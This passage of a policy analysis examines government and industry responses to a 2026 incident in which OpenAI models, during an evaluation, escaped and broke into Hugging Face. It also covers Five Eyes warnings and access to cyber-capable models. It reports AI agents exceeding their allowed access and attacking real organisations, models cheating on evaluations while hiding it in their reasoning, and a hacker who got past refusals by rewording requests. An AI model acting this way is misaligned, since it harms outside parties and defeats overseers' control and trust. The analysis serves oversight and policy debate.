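Several of these proposals were made before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The posted draft of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before the disclosure (Virtualization Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, 2026), although Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the breach as the kind of danger they had in mind when they announced the bill on 23 July. Another Moran bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, 2026), is dated June. OpenAI called for a global framework under American leadership one day before the disclosure (Lehane, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, 2026).

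| Proposal | Date in 2026 | Connection with the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism | 4 June | More than a month older |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Draft of 23 June | Older |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Draft of 13 July, announced 23 July | Sponsors cited the breach when they announced it |
| OpenAI's call for a US-led global framework | 15 July | One day before the first disclosure |
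| Letter against restricting open weights | 24 July | No mention in the text |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | 27 July | Founders gave the breach as a reason |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter by AI company employees | 28 July | Main stated concern is automated AI research |
| Letter on collective cyber defence | 27 August | No mention in the text |

The dates suggest that most of these demands predate the breach. Their supporters then cited it as an example, and each group emphasized the part that suited its position. The proposals are no worse for being older, and Lieu and Moran deserve credit for describing the danger before there was a public example of this size.

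### Open models for every defender

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse its log of the attack after American hosted models refused to do so. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded on X that defenders "everywhere need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones", according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* (2026).

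On 27 July, Nvidia and dozens of other companies founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open tools for cyber defence. Their founding statement, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, concentrated on the danger of depending on a few suppliers. A company that rents access to a model can lose it in the middle of an attack because the supplier's safeguards wrongly block it or the service fails. If hospitals and banks in many countries rely on the same suppliers, one bad decision can leave all of them without help at once. A model on the defender's own servers keeps working, and engineers can adapt it to their systems. For a country with no frontier developer, a model with published weights may be the only capable AI that no foreign company can withdraw.

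The alliance somewhat inflated its main example. Nvidia wrote that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack "and contain the intrusion", and Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, wrote that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only with a Chinese model. Hugging Face had claimed less. Its monitoring found the intruder and its staff closed off the access. GLM-5.2 helped them understand what had happened, which saved valuable days of analysis during the emergency but did not stop the attack.

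A week later the alliance, which by then had more than 120 member organisations, proposed something more practical. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes draft guidelines for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, and the Linux Foundation asked for comments on them. The exchange would confidentially collect reports of AI incidents and near misses, inform the organisations affected, and publish advice on recurring failures. This addresses what went wrong in July much more directly than open models do. The exchange could collect reports of near misses like OpenAI's alert of 27 June, which staff looked into and let pass.

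But the alliance's published list of members does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, all of which had disclosed that their models hacked outsiders. It also does not include Z.AI, which developed GLM-5.2. Sharing information about incidents will be of limited use if the companies most likely to have incidents do not take part.

Many of the same companies signed a separate letter, dated 24 July, that opposed restricting open weights. Its first 25 signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. More than 270 had joined by 3 August, including OpenAI and Google, according to the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the campaign to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models. Shortly before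 the letter appeared, Axios had reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on the leading Chinese models.

NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is addressed to the US government and asks for very little that involves other countries. The signers wanted computing power for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation as a legitimate technique, but accepted that some efforts to extract value from closed models are unlawful. Still, publishing weights is a way to share defensive tools across borders without a treaty, approval or a decision about which countries deserve trust.

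### The reply that open models also arm attackers

The signers conceded the main weakness of their position, that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. Attackers can then use the same model that defenders use.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which had not signed, addressed this point in a statement on the company's website on 27 July. He denied ever having wanted a ban on open-weight models, and argued that forbidding American businesses to use them would do nothing about criminals. But he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with ordinary materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

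Software is a less extreme case, because a company can sometimes repair a flaw within hours of finding it. That favours defenders with good engineers and modern systems. A hospital may have to wait months to take an old machine offline, and an attacker with the same model needs to find only one flaw the hospital has not yet repaired. Open models could therefore help the best defenders while making things worse for the weakest, whom most calls for cooperation are supposed to protect.

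The breach cannot settle this argument. Closed models carried out the attack and an open one helped with the clean-up, which seems to favor openness. But Perrigo notes that open models were widely thought to be only three to six months behind the models that attacked Hugging Face. By that estimate, anyone could download a comparable model around the end of 2026 and use it without supervision.

Amodei wanted governments to require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Testing before release matters most for open models, because nobody can withdraw them afterward. He said the tests would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party "would need to be on board". He thought China might agree, at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would harm it too.

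David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, rejected the idea in August. He compared it to the offices that issue driving licences in the United States, predicted long waits for approval, and said the tests would handicap the country against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026). Sacks and Amodei disagreed mainly about China. Sacks's objection would be much weaker if Beijing were willing to accept similar tests. Otherwise, American tests would not reduce the danger from Chinese open models.

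### Chinese commentators on borders and blind spots

Chinese commentators on the breach wrote about technological barriers and offered no such tests. Two days after OpenAI's admission, the state-run Global Times gathered expert reactions in *Chinese oepn-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026). Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute said that dividing technology communities along political lines would create "blind spots in global security defenses". Liu Dian of Fudan University wanted China and the United States to work together on technology development, risk monitoring and security response.

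*Who's watching the machines?* (Yang, 2026), a commentary in the state magazine Beijing Review, developed the argument further. Yang argued that the American policy of guarding a limited set of technologies very closely, known as "small yard, high fence", disrupts the sharing of security information and the joint repair of software flaws. Yang also warned that because agents can cross borders instantly while laws and emergency procedures cannot, the time for an effective response may run out before two governments have made contact.

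There is a serious argument that a hotline like the one Obama and Xi set up in 2015 might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding after cyberattacks, even if the two countries agreed on nothing else. If agents attacked a Chinese company from servers in the United States, its engineers would have no obvious person to call. An accident could look like a deliberate attack by the US government, and neither government would readily believe the other's explanation.

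The Hugging Face breach is poor evidence for the case for international cooperation on AI security. Attacker and victim were both American, and the delay in connecting them came from OpenAI not knowing what its own models were doing. Hugging Face also needed no cooperation from China to use GLM-5.2, because it could download the model. The episode does support the narrower claim that an American ban on Chinese models would have taken away a tool that an American company found useful in an emergency.

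The narrower claim is also the one that serves Chinese companies, and the Global Times article moves quickly from the breach to the popularity of Chinese models and the growing opposition to American curbs. Yang also overstated the Chinese contribution by writing that Chinese technology had "ultimately neutralized" the incident. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026), an opinion piece in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, made a similar case for cooperation. Wei is a former correspondent for Chinese state television.

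None of this was an official proposal. The only government statement in the Global Times article came from Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, who said that politicising technology would hold back AI around the world. Lin was responding to an American accusation that Moonshot had copied an Anthropic model, and did not address the breach. State media are unlikely to print arguments that Beijing dislikes, so the articles probably show which themes the government found useful. But they do not commit the government to sharing warnings, and no official Chinese offer of joint monitoring appears to have followed.

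### Casar's three demands and the bills in Congress

The day after OpenAI's admission, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, posted a demand for regular and independent safety tests, mandatory disclosure of security incidents, and international cooperation to protect people from "absolute disaster". The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) quotes his post.

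His first two demands relate more closely to the breach than most of what others proposed. After the June alert, OpenAI had decided on its own that it was safe to continue the evaluation, and no law required it to tell anyone. Such rules could also protect people abroad without a treaty, since the companies with the most capable models are mostly American and Hugging Face has users worldwide.

On 10 August, Casar and 28 other members of Congress asked OpenAI for its logs and for answers to more than 23 questions, including how often its models had reached the internet without permission and when the company could have stopped the attack (Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026)). The same day, he led a letter requesting hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Its signers admitted that Congress had "so far completely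 failed to respond" (quoted in Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026)). They belonged to the minority party in the House, so they could not compel OpenAI to release the logs or force hearings.

OpenAI answered the letter it received without releasing the logs. Anthropic, which had received a similar one about its own incidents, also provided no logs and left most of the questions at least partly unanswered, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office. Complete logs of a successful attack presumably contain working attack commands and private data, which is a good reason not to publish them but a weaker reason to refuse to show them to lawmakers in confidence. According to Platformer, OpenAI had already let three researchers from METR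 and Redwood study the incident for six days, so it was willing to show its records to outsiders of its choosing.

Other members of Congress proposed laws. On the day of OpenAI's admission, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a testing framework and a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). Six House members from both parties wanted independent security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep the ability to restrict or shut down their models and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so.

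An order to shut a model down would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI learned only a week after the intrusion that its models were responsible. Moran's reporting bill more directly addresses what went wrong. It would require developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, who could share the reports with other agencies to stop a threat. Companies would face penalties of up to $2 million per violation, with each further day counting as a new violation. Material prepared only for a report could not be used against them in court. If such a law had covered an alert like the one on 27 June, someone outside OpenAI could at least have asked why the test was still running.

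By late August, Moran's bill had gained two Democratic co-sponsors but had not received a recorded vote, according to PolicyRisk (2026). Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, was among those calling for a congressional investigation, and described the breach in its letter as a "historic inflection point" (Public Citizen). Casar's office did not repeat his third demand, international cooperation, in its announcements about the companies or the hearings.

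### Britain's institute and its own incident

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the breach carried "material national security risks", according to *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7* (informationmatters). Before the breach, when announcing an AI security agreement with Australia, Narayan had argued that no country could deal with such risks alone (UK government).

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility. AISI found that every model it had checked sometimes broke the rules of a test, and that neither the models' answers to questions about this nor their written reasoning reliably revealed it. Al Jazeera summarised the lesson as a need for independent monitoring. AISI itself wrote of "robust monitoring", meaning that people must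 watch what a model does because its own account is not enough.

A week later, on 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic during a test of hacking skills and found that some of the agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, and the investigation found no resulting harm. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran, so it caught the problem through general network security.

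Unlike in OpenAI's case, nothing escaped, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. AISI admitted that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as newer ones became more capable. It promised real-time monitoring and tighter control of internet access, and said it intended to have METR conduct an outside review of the incident.

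That last step is the best argument for independent monitoring in this affair. AISI is a public body that sells no models and exists to find this kind of behaviour, yet it also missed what was happening in its own test for several days. If a specialised government tester needs someone to check its work, a company under pressure to release its next model presumably does too.

AISI's incident also crossed borders in a way that the Hugging Face breach did not, because a British agency was testing American models that acted on GitHub, an American platform. AISI told GitHub, helped remove what the agents had left behind, and worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation. This cooperation seems to have worked without a new agreement, probably because AISI knew at once whose agents they were and had working relations with both developers. A company or country without such contacts might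 not get the same help.

### Slowing down together

A week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing the development of AI by AI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed with the White House the need to slow down (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

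The signers argued that no company or country can slow down alone without being overtaken by its rivals. Fortune (2026) connected the letter with the alarm that the breach had caused inside the companies, and Altman called the breach the first he had experienced "viscerally". A slower race would give developers more time to understand their models and build proper safeguards before testing the models on dangerous tasks. But it would not by itself have made OpenAI's staff stop the evaluation in June, since stopping would have delayed them by only days and hardly affected their place in the race.

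Verification is the hard part of an agreement. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that companies and countries would need a way to check that everyone else was keeping to it. The employees asked only that verification tools be developed, since Scher and Thiergart had found in 2024 that most of the methods were far from ready.

On 4 September, three lawmakers who had led the drafting of state AI safety laws urged frontier AI companies to coordinate without waiting for governments. Their statement, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), called the recent behaviour of AI models a "warning shot". Under their proposed Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, the companies would negotiate limits among themselves and let third parties verify them (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*). The lawmakers presented the framework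 as a stopgap, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

Such a pact could begin sooner than a treaty, but Chinese developers would probably not join, and agreements between competitors to hold back their products can raise problems under American antitrust law. The companies would probably want the US government to promise not to prosecute them, so they would have to involve it before long.

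### The open letter of 27 August

The letter that OpenAI published on 27 August drew support from a broader group than any of these proposals. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and the payment companies Visa and Mastercard signed it, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). The first reports put the number of signers at more than 100, and TechInformed later put it at 150.

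OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warned that attacks using AI would become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months", and that defenders had limited time to prepare. Its signers set out three principles: present security is not good enough, more defenders need AI that can find and repair flaws, and the response must be collective and global.

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had signed the July letter on open weights, but Anthropic had refused. The four companies could agree in August because they all wanted defenders to have capable AI, and the new letter did not specify whether the models should be open or closed. The signers came closest to taking a side when they made the largely uncontroversial point that worldwide progress could be a good thing because "no single company should control the future".

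The letter's signers made separate requests of organisations in general, security companies, governments and AI developers. They asked every organisation to treat cyber defence as an emergency for its leaders, repair its most dangerous weaknesses first and replace old systems. They asked security companies to test defences continuously, make their tools affordable for essential services to operate, and judge progress by how many organisations they protect and how quickly they contain attacks. The signers set no targets for these measures.

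### What the signers wanted from governments

The signers asked governments to coordinate cyber defence at local, national and international levels, and to strengthen "existing" channels for sharing intelligence and responding to incidents around the world. That wording makes the request easy to accept, but it does not address the problem the breach exposed. Fortune notes that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI found the connection. Nothing published suggests that the report helped to identify the attacker. The leading AI developers could already exchange some warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, but the signers did not ask for a channel through which any victim of an attack could reach all the developers at once.

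The signers also asked governments to fund cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack the staff or budget to act, such as water utilities and hospitals. This is probably the strongest request in the letter, because better AI won't help a small utility much if it has nobody to install the fixes. But the signers named no amount and did not say whether rich countries should pay for poorer ones, which matters if the response is meant to be global.

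The companies also asked governments to speed up the expansion of trusted access programmes, through which developers give approved defenders abilities they withhold from other customers. Developers control this access, but according to Perrigo, American developers restrict help with cybersecurity partly because the White House fears that adversaries would benefit. The companies may therefore have wanted official permission to loosen those restrictions.

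Finally, the signers said that governments should "impose costs on attackers", but did not elaborate. The phrase could cover arrests, sanctions, seizing stolen money or hacking back, and governments disagree sharply about the last. The recommendation also assumes that attackers can be deterred, but the models that broke into Hugging Face had no money or careers to lose, and the signers surely did not mean that governments should punish OpenAI.

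### What they asked of AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic suggested that developers provide responsible access to their models, "significant funding", training and hands-on help, especially for essential services with small budgets. They also suggested that developers share tools and threat assessments with governments, security companies and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. These suggestions to the industry were in effect promises about the two companies' own conduct, but they included no sums or dates.

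The request most relevant to the breach is that developers make sure agents' identities are "traceable and accountable" and share good practice in continuous monitoring. If every agent carried reliable identification of who runs it, a victim could call the right company at once, and Hugging Face might not have spent a week wondering who was responsible.

But an identity helps trace an agent only while the agent uses it. OpenAI's models got in with stolen credentials, so Hugging Face's systems would have shown activity from legitimate accounts. To trace such an agent, its developer has to keep complete records of what it does and search them when another company reports an attack. A promise to do this would have been more useful, and it is stricter than anything in the letter.

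The developers' list also omits any request to confine agents securely during tests, stop a test after a serious alert or tell others when an agent gets out. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026) put the letter in the context of the breach, which the letter itself does not mention.

### Signers whose models did the hacking

Jake Williams, a security expert at IANS Research, told CPO Magazine that the letter involved a "very real conflict of interest", because the major AI companies behind it had recently failed to contain their own agents. He suspected them of shifting attention from their mistakes to a danger nobody could do anything about.

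The second half of that charge does not fit the text, which is rather hopeful about what defenders can achieve. OpenAI was not hiding its failure either, since it had published its technical report on the breach the day before. The warning also does not depend on the honesty of the people who gave it. If a developer's own models could break into a well-run technology company through ordinary weaknesses, other people's models will soon be able to do the same to a water utility.

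The objection is much stronger against the letter's requests. A developer's failure led to the breach, yet most of the proposed work would fall to other people, who would have to replace old systems, test defences and pay for it all. Several signers would also earn money from this work. Governments are to support hospitals and utilities "through trusted security providers and partners", which is how many of the signers would describe themselves. A critic who blogs as flyingpenguin observed that almost all the security vendors had signed, while most of the other groups the letter addressed had not.

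Some companies signed OpenAI's letter for their own reasons. Frank (2026), in *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense*, argued that the weaknesses already exist, whoever exploits them, and that defenders improve when they can study and reproduce attackers' methods. SpecterOps, his security company, had worked that way for years. The argument is sound and does not depend on trusting OpenAI. It also shows how little a company had to accept to sign. TechInformed found no deadlines or binding commitments in the letter, so a developer that ignored the next alert would not have broken any promise.

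### Government action after the letter

No government appears to have publicly adopted the letter's programme or announced funding in response to it by early December 2026. The most direct official reactions to the breach itself were questions. On 4 September, a British parliamentary committee asked Narayan what the government had concluded about the breach's implications for its AI safety framework (UK Parliament, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In July, a White House official had said that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was monitoring the situation. None of the bills that lawmakers promoted after the breach appears to have become law.

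The United States did act against attackers that autumn. After the October theft from Binance, the Justice Department obtained court authority to seize or restrain part of the stolen cryptocurrency, but American officials had pursued North Korean thieves for years and did not need AI companies to urge them. On 8 September, three American agencies also asked AI developers to compare their observations of suspicious accounts, but the request concerned distillation by Chinese companies, not agents that escape from tests.

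The July letter on open weights came closest to getting what its signers wanted. Washington had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October, though its wish to avoid friction with Beijing may explain that better than the letter's 270 signatures. The request was also the easiest to grant, because it required no government action.

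## The Five Eyes warning and the sharing of defensive AI

On 22 June 2026, almost three weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes urged business leaders to prepare for attacks carried out with AI. The Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies named no particular attack and seem to have based their warning mainly on what they expected AI to be able to do soon. They also advised defenders to use AI, though the United States had restricted foreign access to some of the models best at finding software flaws ten days earlier. In December, when AI companies found weaknesses in widely used encryption, American officials secretly briefed Britain, and officials elsewhere in Europe worried about depending on American intelligence agencies.

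### A warning that names no attack

Six officials, two of them American, signed the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations within months. They wrote that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs, makes attacks faster and more complex, and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack.

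The signers came closest to citing an incident when they wrote that adversaries "are already using AI to move faster and more effectively", but they did not name the adversaries or any victims. They had cases to choose from. Anthropic had described the Claude campaign seven months earlier, and Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says Google had recently reported that a criminal group used AI to find a flaw in its software. The signers may have left out the Claude campaign partly because citing it would have required all five governments to endorse an attribution that China disputes.

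Other accounts of the call also focus on AI's capabilities. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, attributes the call to frontier AI's ability to find and exploit flaws at unprecedented speed and scale. The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) links the call to Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos models were unusually good at finding flaws. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) mentions fears that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could quickly catch up with American AI.

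The agencies published no figures with their warning, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had released some in March. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the NCSC's tests of AI models on a simulated attack against a company. Over 18 months, the best public models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 per attempt. None finished it, and defenders could detect the models' network activity fairly easily. These results support the prediction of rapid change, though they don't show how soon real attackers would benefit.

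The Hugging Face breach soon made the warning seem timely, although the breach came from an American company's own test rather than from the adversaries the agencies had warned about.

### Advice for companies and no request to other states

The agencies asked organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be exposed, install patches faster, deal with outdated systems, limit access to critical systems, and rehearse their response to a breach. They conceded that "these actions are not new". They also wanted boards and executives to take responsibility for security instead of leaving it to technical staff, and they wanted defenders to use AI to find flaws and respond to attacks.

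The Five Eyes partners described their partnership as "deep and transparent" and called on leaders across industry, including software vendors, to work together, but made no request of other states. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) said the warning was intended for senior decision-makers around the world, but its follow-up addressed organisations in Canada.

Companies could act on this advice at once, without a treaty or anyone's permission. It was sensible because the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far mostly exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out. The agencies were less helpful to organisations that know what is wrong but cannot afford to fix it. They called outdated systems "strategic liabilities" but offered no money to replace them. OpenAI's August letter repeated much of this advice but also asked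 governments for funding.

### Who could use the strongest models

Anthropic claimed that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. Chatham House, a research institute in London, lists a few foreign exceptions, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which received access, and the European Union, which Anthropic offered access after talks. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and offered the model to defenders whose identity it had verified. Most other governments and central banks had neither model.

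On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Mythos and Fable, its most advanced models, to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Reports suggested that officials acted because someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and on 1 July Fable became available abroad again with tighter safeguards.

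Both models were therefore still off on 22 June, when two American agencies joined their allies in advising the world to defend itself with AI. The advice still had some value because defenders could use other models, but the shutdown showed allied governments that they could lose the best tools overnight through a decision they had no part in. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) found that the episode had increased Europe's appetite for AI under its own control.

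A country can benefit from a model it cannot use, because if a company with access to Mythos finds and repairs a flaw in a common operating system, users everywhere receive the repair in the next update. On the day of the Five Eyes call, OpenAI announced a project with the security company Trail of Bits to improve open-source software in this way. But foreign companies are unlikely to examine the software that a country has written for its own tax office or power grid, so the country's own engineers need a capable model to check it.

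### What middle powers can do

Chatham House published its analysis on 3 June, before the American restriction and the Five Eyes call. It described two options for middle powers, meaning countries with some international influence but no frontier AI developer. They could align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access to models, or they could coordinate with one another.

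Chatham House saw some merit in alignment, since the next model as capable as Mythos will probably come from one of those two countries. But it warned that a favoured partner might still lose access in a crisis. Nine days later, close allies did lose access to the models, along with everyone else, under a Commerce Department order.

Chatham House wanted to strengthen an existing network through which Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and others share information about AI risks. Members could also issue threat warnings and form teams to respond to attacks across borders. They could set up groups in which companies and governments exchange information. They could also negotiate as a bloc with AI companies, since the companies want customers to trust them and have no interest in widespread disruption. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host discreet channels for emergencies.

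These measures would help countries warn one another, but they would not give them access to a model. Chatham House also expected the bloc to bargain mainly with companies. That approach works only while companies decide who gets access, and the June order showed that the US government can overrule them.

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, wrote after the shutdown and focused more on dependence. They argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of a country's cyber defence, but they think the danger still lies ahead, because basic security failings still cause most successful intrusions. Most countries cannot realistically build their own frontier model, because the cost of keeping up with the leaders grows two to three and a half times each year and two countries control about 90 percent of the relevant computing power.

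They therefore recommend several partial measures at once. Countries should negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, keep open-weight models as a reserve, pool resources with their neighbours, train and retain specialists, and continue to invest in ordinary security.

The history of satellite navigation suggests that guarantees will be the weakest of these. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance with Washington, Europe built its own system, Galileo, because it couldn't fully trust any American assurance. The same doubt would apply to a promise about AI models. Europe could afford Galileo, but few countries could afford to train a new frontier model every year, so many may have to accept a guarantee they don't fully trust.

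### Open-weight models and the remaining gap

Four days after the Five Eyes call, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that if open-weight models are good enough, unequal access matters much less and restricting the best closed models achieves little. He thought governments should prepare for anyone being able to run a model as good as Mythos on a desktop computer, and should focus on securing systems instead of on export bans and stricter safeguards.

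Uren described a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. The hacker carelessly edited his own CV on a machine he used for attacks. The two models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and when they did, he reworded the request and claimed to have permission. Uren believed the hacker could by then have done as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, because ordinary hacking no longer required a frontier model.

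He also thought the Five Eyes agencies had concluded that it was no longer possible to keep these abilities from attackers. The agencies did not write that, and the US government was trying to keep the abilities from attackers in the same month, so at least part of one member's government disagreed.

In a test published in July, British and American government testers compared Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 with the leading closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results.

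| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit tasks (out of 41) in which the model could run any code it chose | 0 | About 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 did better than earlier open-weight models, and it completed one attack in ten attempts, which is enough to worry a poorly defended company. But it never achieved the most serious result on the exploit tasks, while the best closed models did so about half the time. Uren was therefore right about routine hacking, but Kimi K3 was still far behind the best closed models at writing exploits, the skill that had made Mythos worth restricting. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary foreign customer would get less help from those models than the testers did.

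Restricting the best models may delay attackers and give defenders who have access to those models time to fix their systems. Others can use open-weight models, but China could stop its companies from releasing new ones, which would leave countries that rely on Chinese models with increasingly outdated versions.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December

Public-key cryptography lets computers communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key, and it protects web traffic, banking and software updates. It depends on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so the American standards agency NIST has issued post-quantum standards based on different problems, and organisations are gradually switching to them.

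In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They also brought forward their own switch to the post-quantum standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

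On 2 December the NSA had already urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). Britain's NCSC responded the same day with its own advice to British organisations. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, and that his agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

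This quick warning to an ally was cooperation in its simplest form, and it required neither an attack nor a new agreement. The companies found the weaknesses in their own tests, and the two agencies already had secure channels and decades of experience keeping each other's secrets. The briefing let Whitehouse reassure the public with some authority. He said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and noted that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic.

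But Britain had no control over the information it received. Whitehouse said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". His agency also kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. Outsiders can't tell whether the British consider the weaknesses less urgent than Anthropic and OpenAI do, or doubt that large organisations can move faster.

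### Who was left outside

Some companies also received a briefing. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his firm was one of them and called the matter "a big deal", but could not share details, according to YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026). It is not publicly clear whether Australia, Canada and New Zealand received the same information as Britain.

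Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, also recommended a fast switch to quantum-safe cryptography on 3 December (*BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026)). It is equally unclear whether the BSI knew more than the public did. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) found that European officials and researchers feared having to accept American intelligence agencies as the final judges of their digital security. The NSA also spies on foreign communications, so it could benefit from a weakness that it knows about and a foreign government does not. There is no public evidence that the NSA has exploited this weakness, but European governments cannot rule that out from a press release.

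Independent cryptographers could not examine the weaknesses either. The companies wrote that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Normally, other experts can read and check those attempts.

### Whether to publish the details

Secrecy is easier to justify here than for most software flaws, because replacing an encryption method across the internet takes years. The NSA warned that hostile states are also storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and nobody can protect a message that someone has already copied. Publishing the method of breaking the encryption might let those states read the messages at once. Defenders can switch to the post-quantum standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones.

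They would still benefit from knowing which algorithms are affected. A bank with thousands of systems cannot replace everything at once, so it has to decide where to begin. The NSA's technical advice helps a little, because it tells administrators to list the algorithms they use and flag certain older types. But the agency did not identify the affected algorithms, so a bank that follows the advice may still start in the wrong place.

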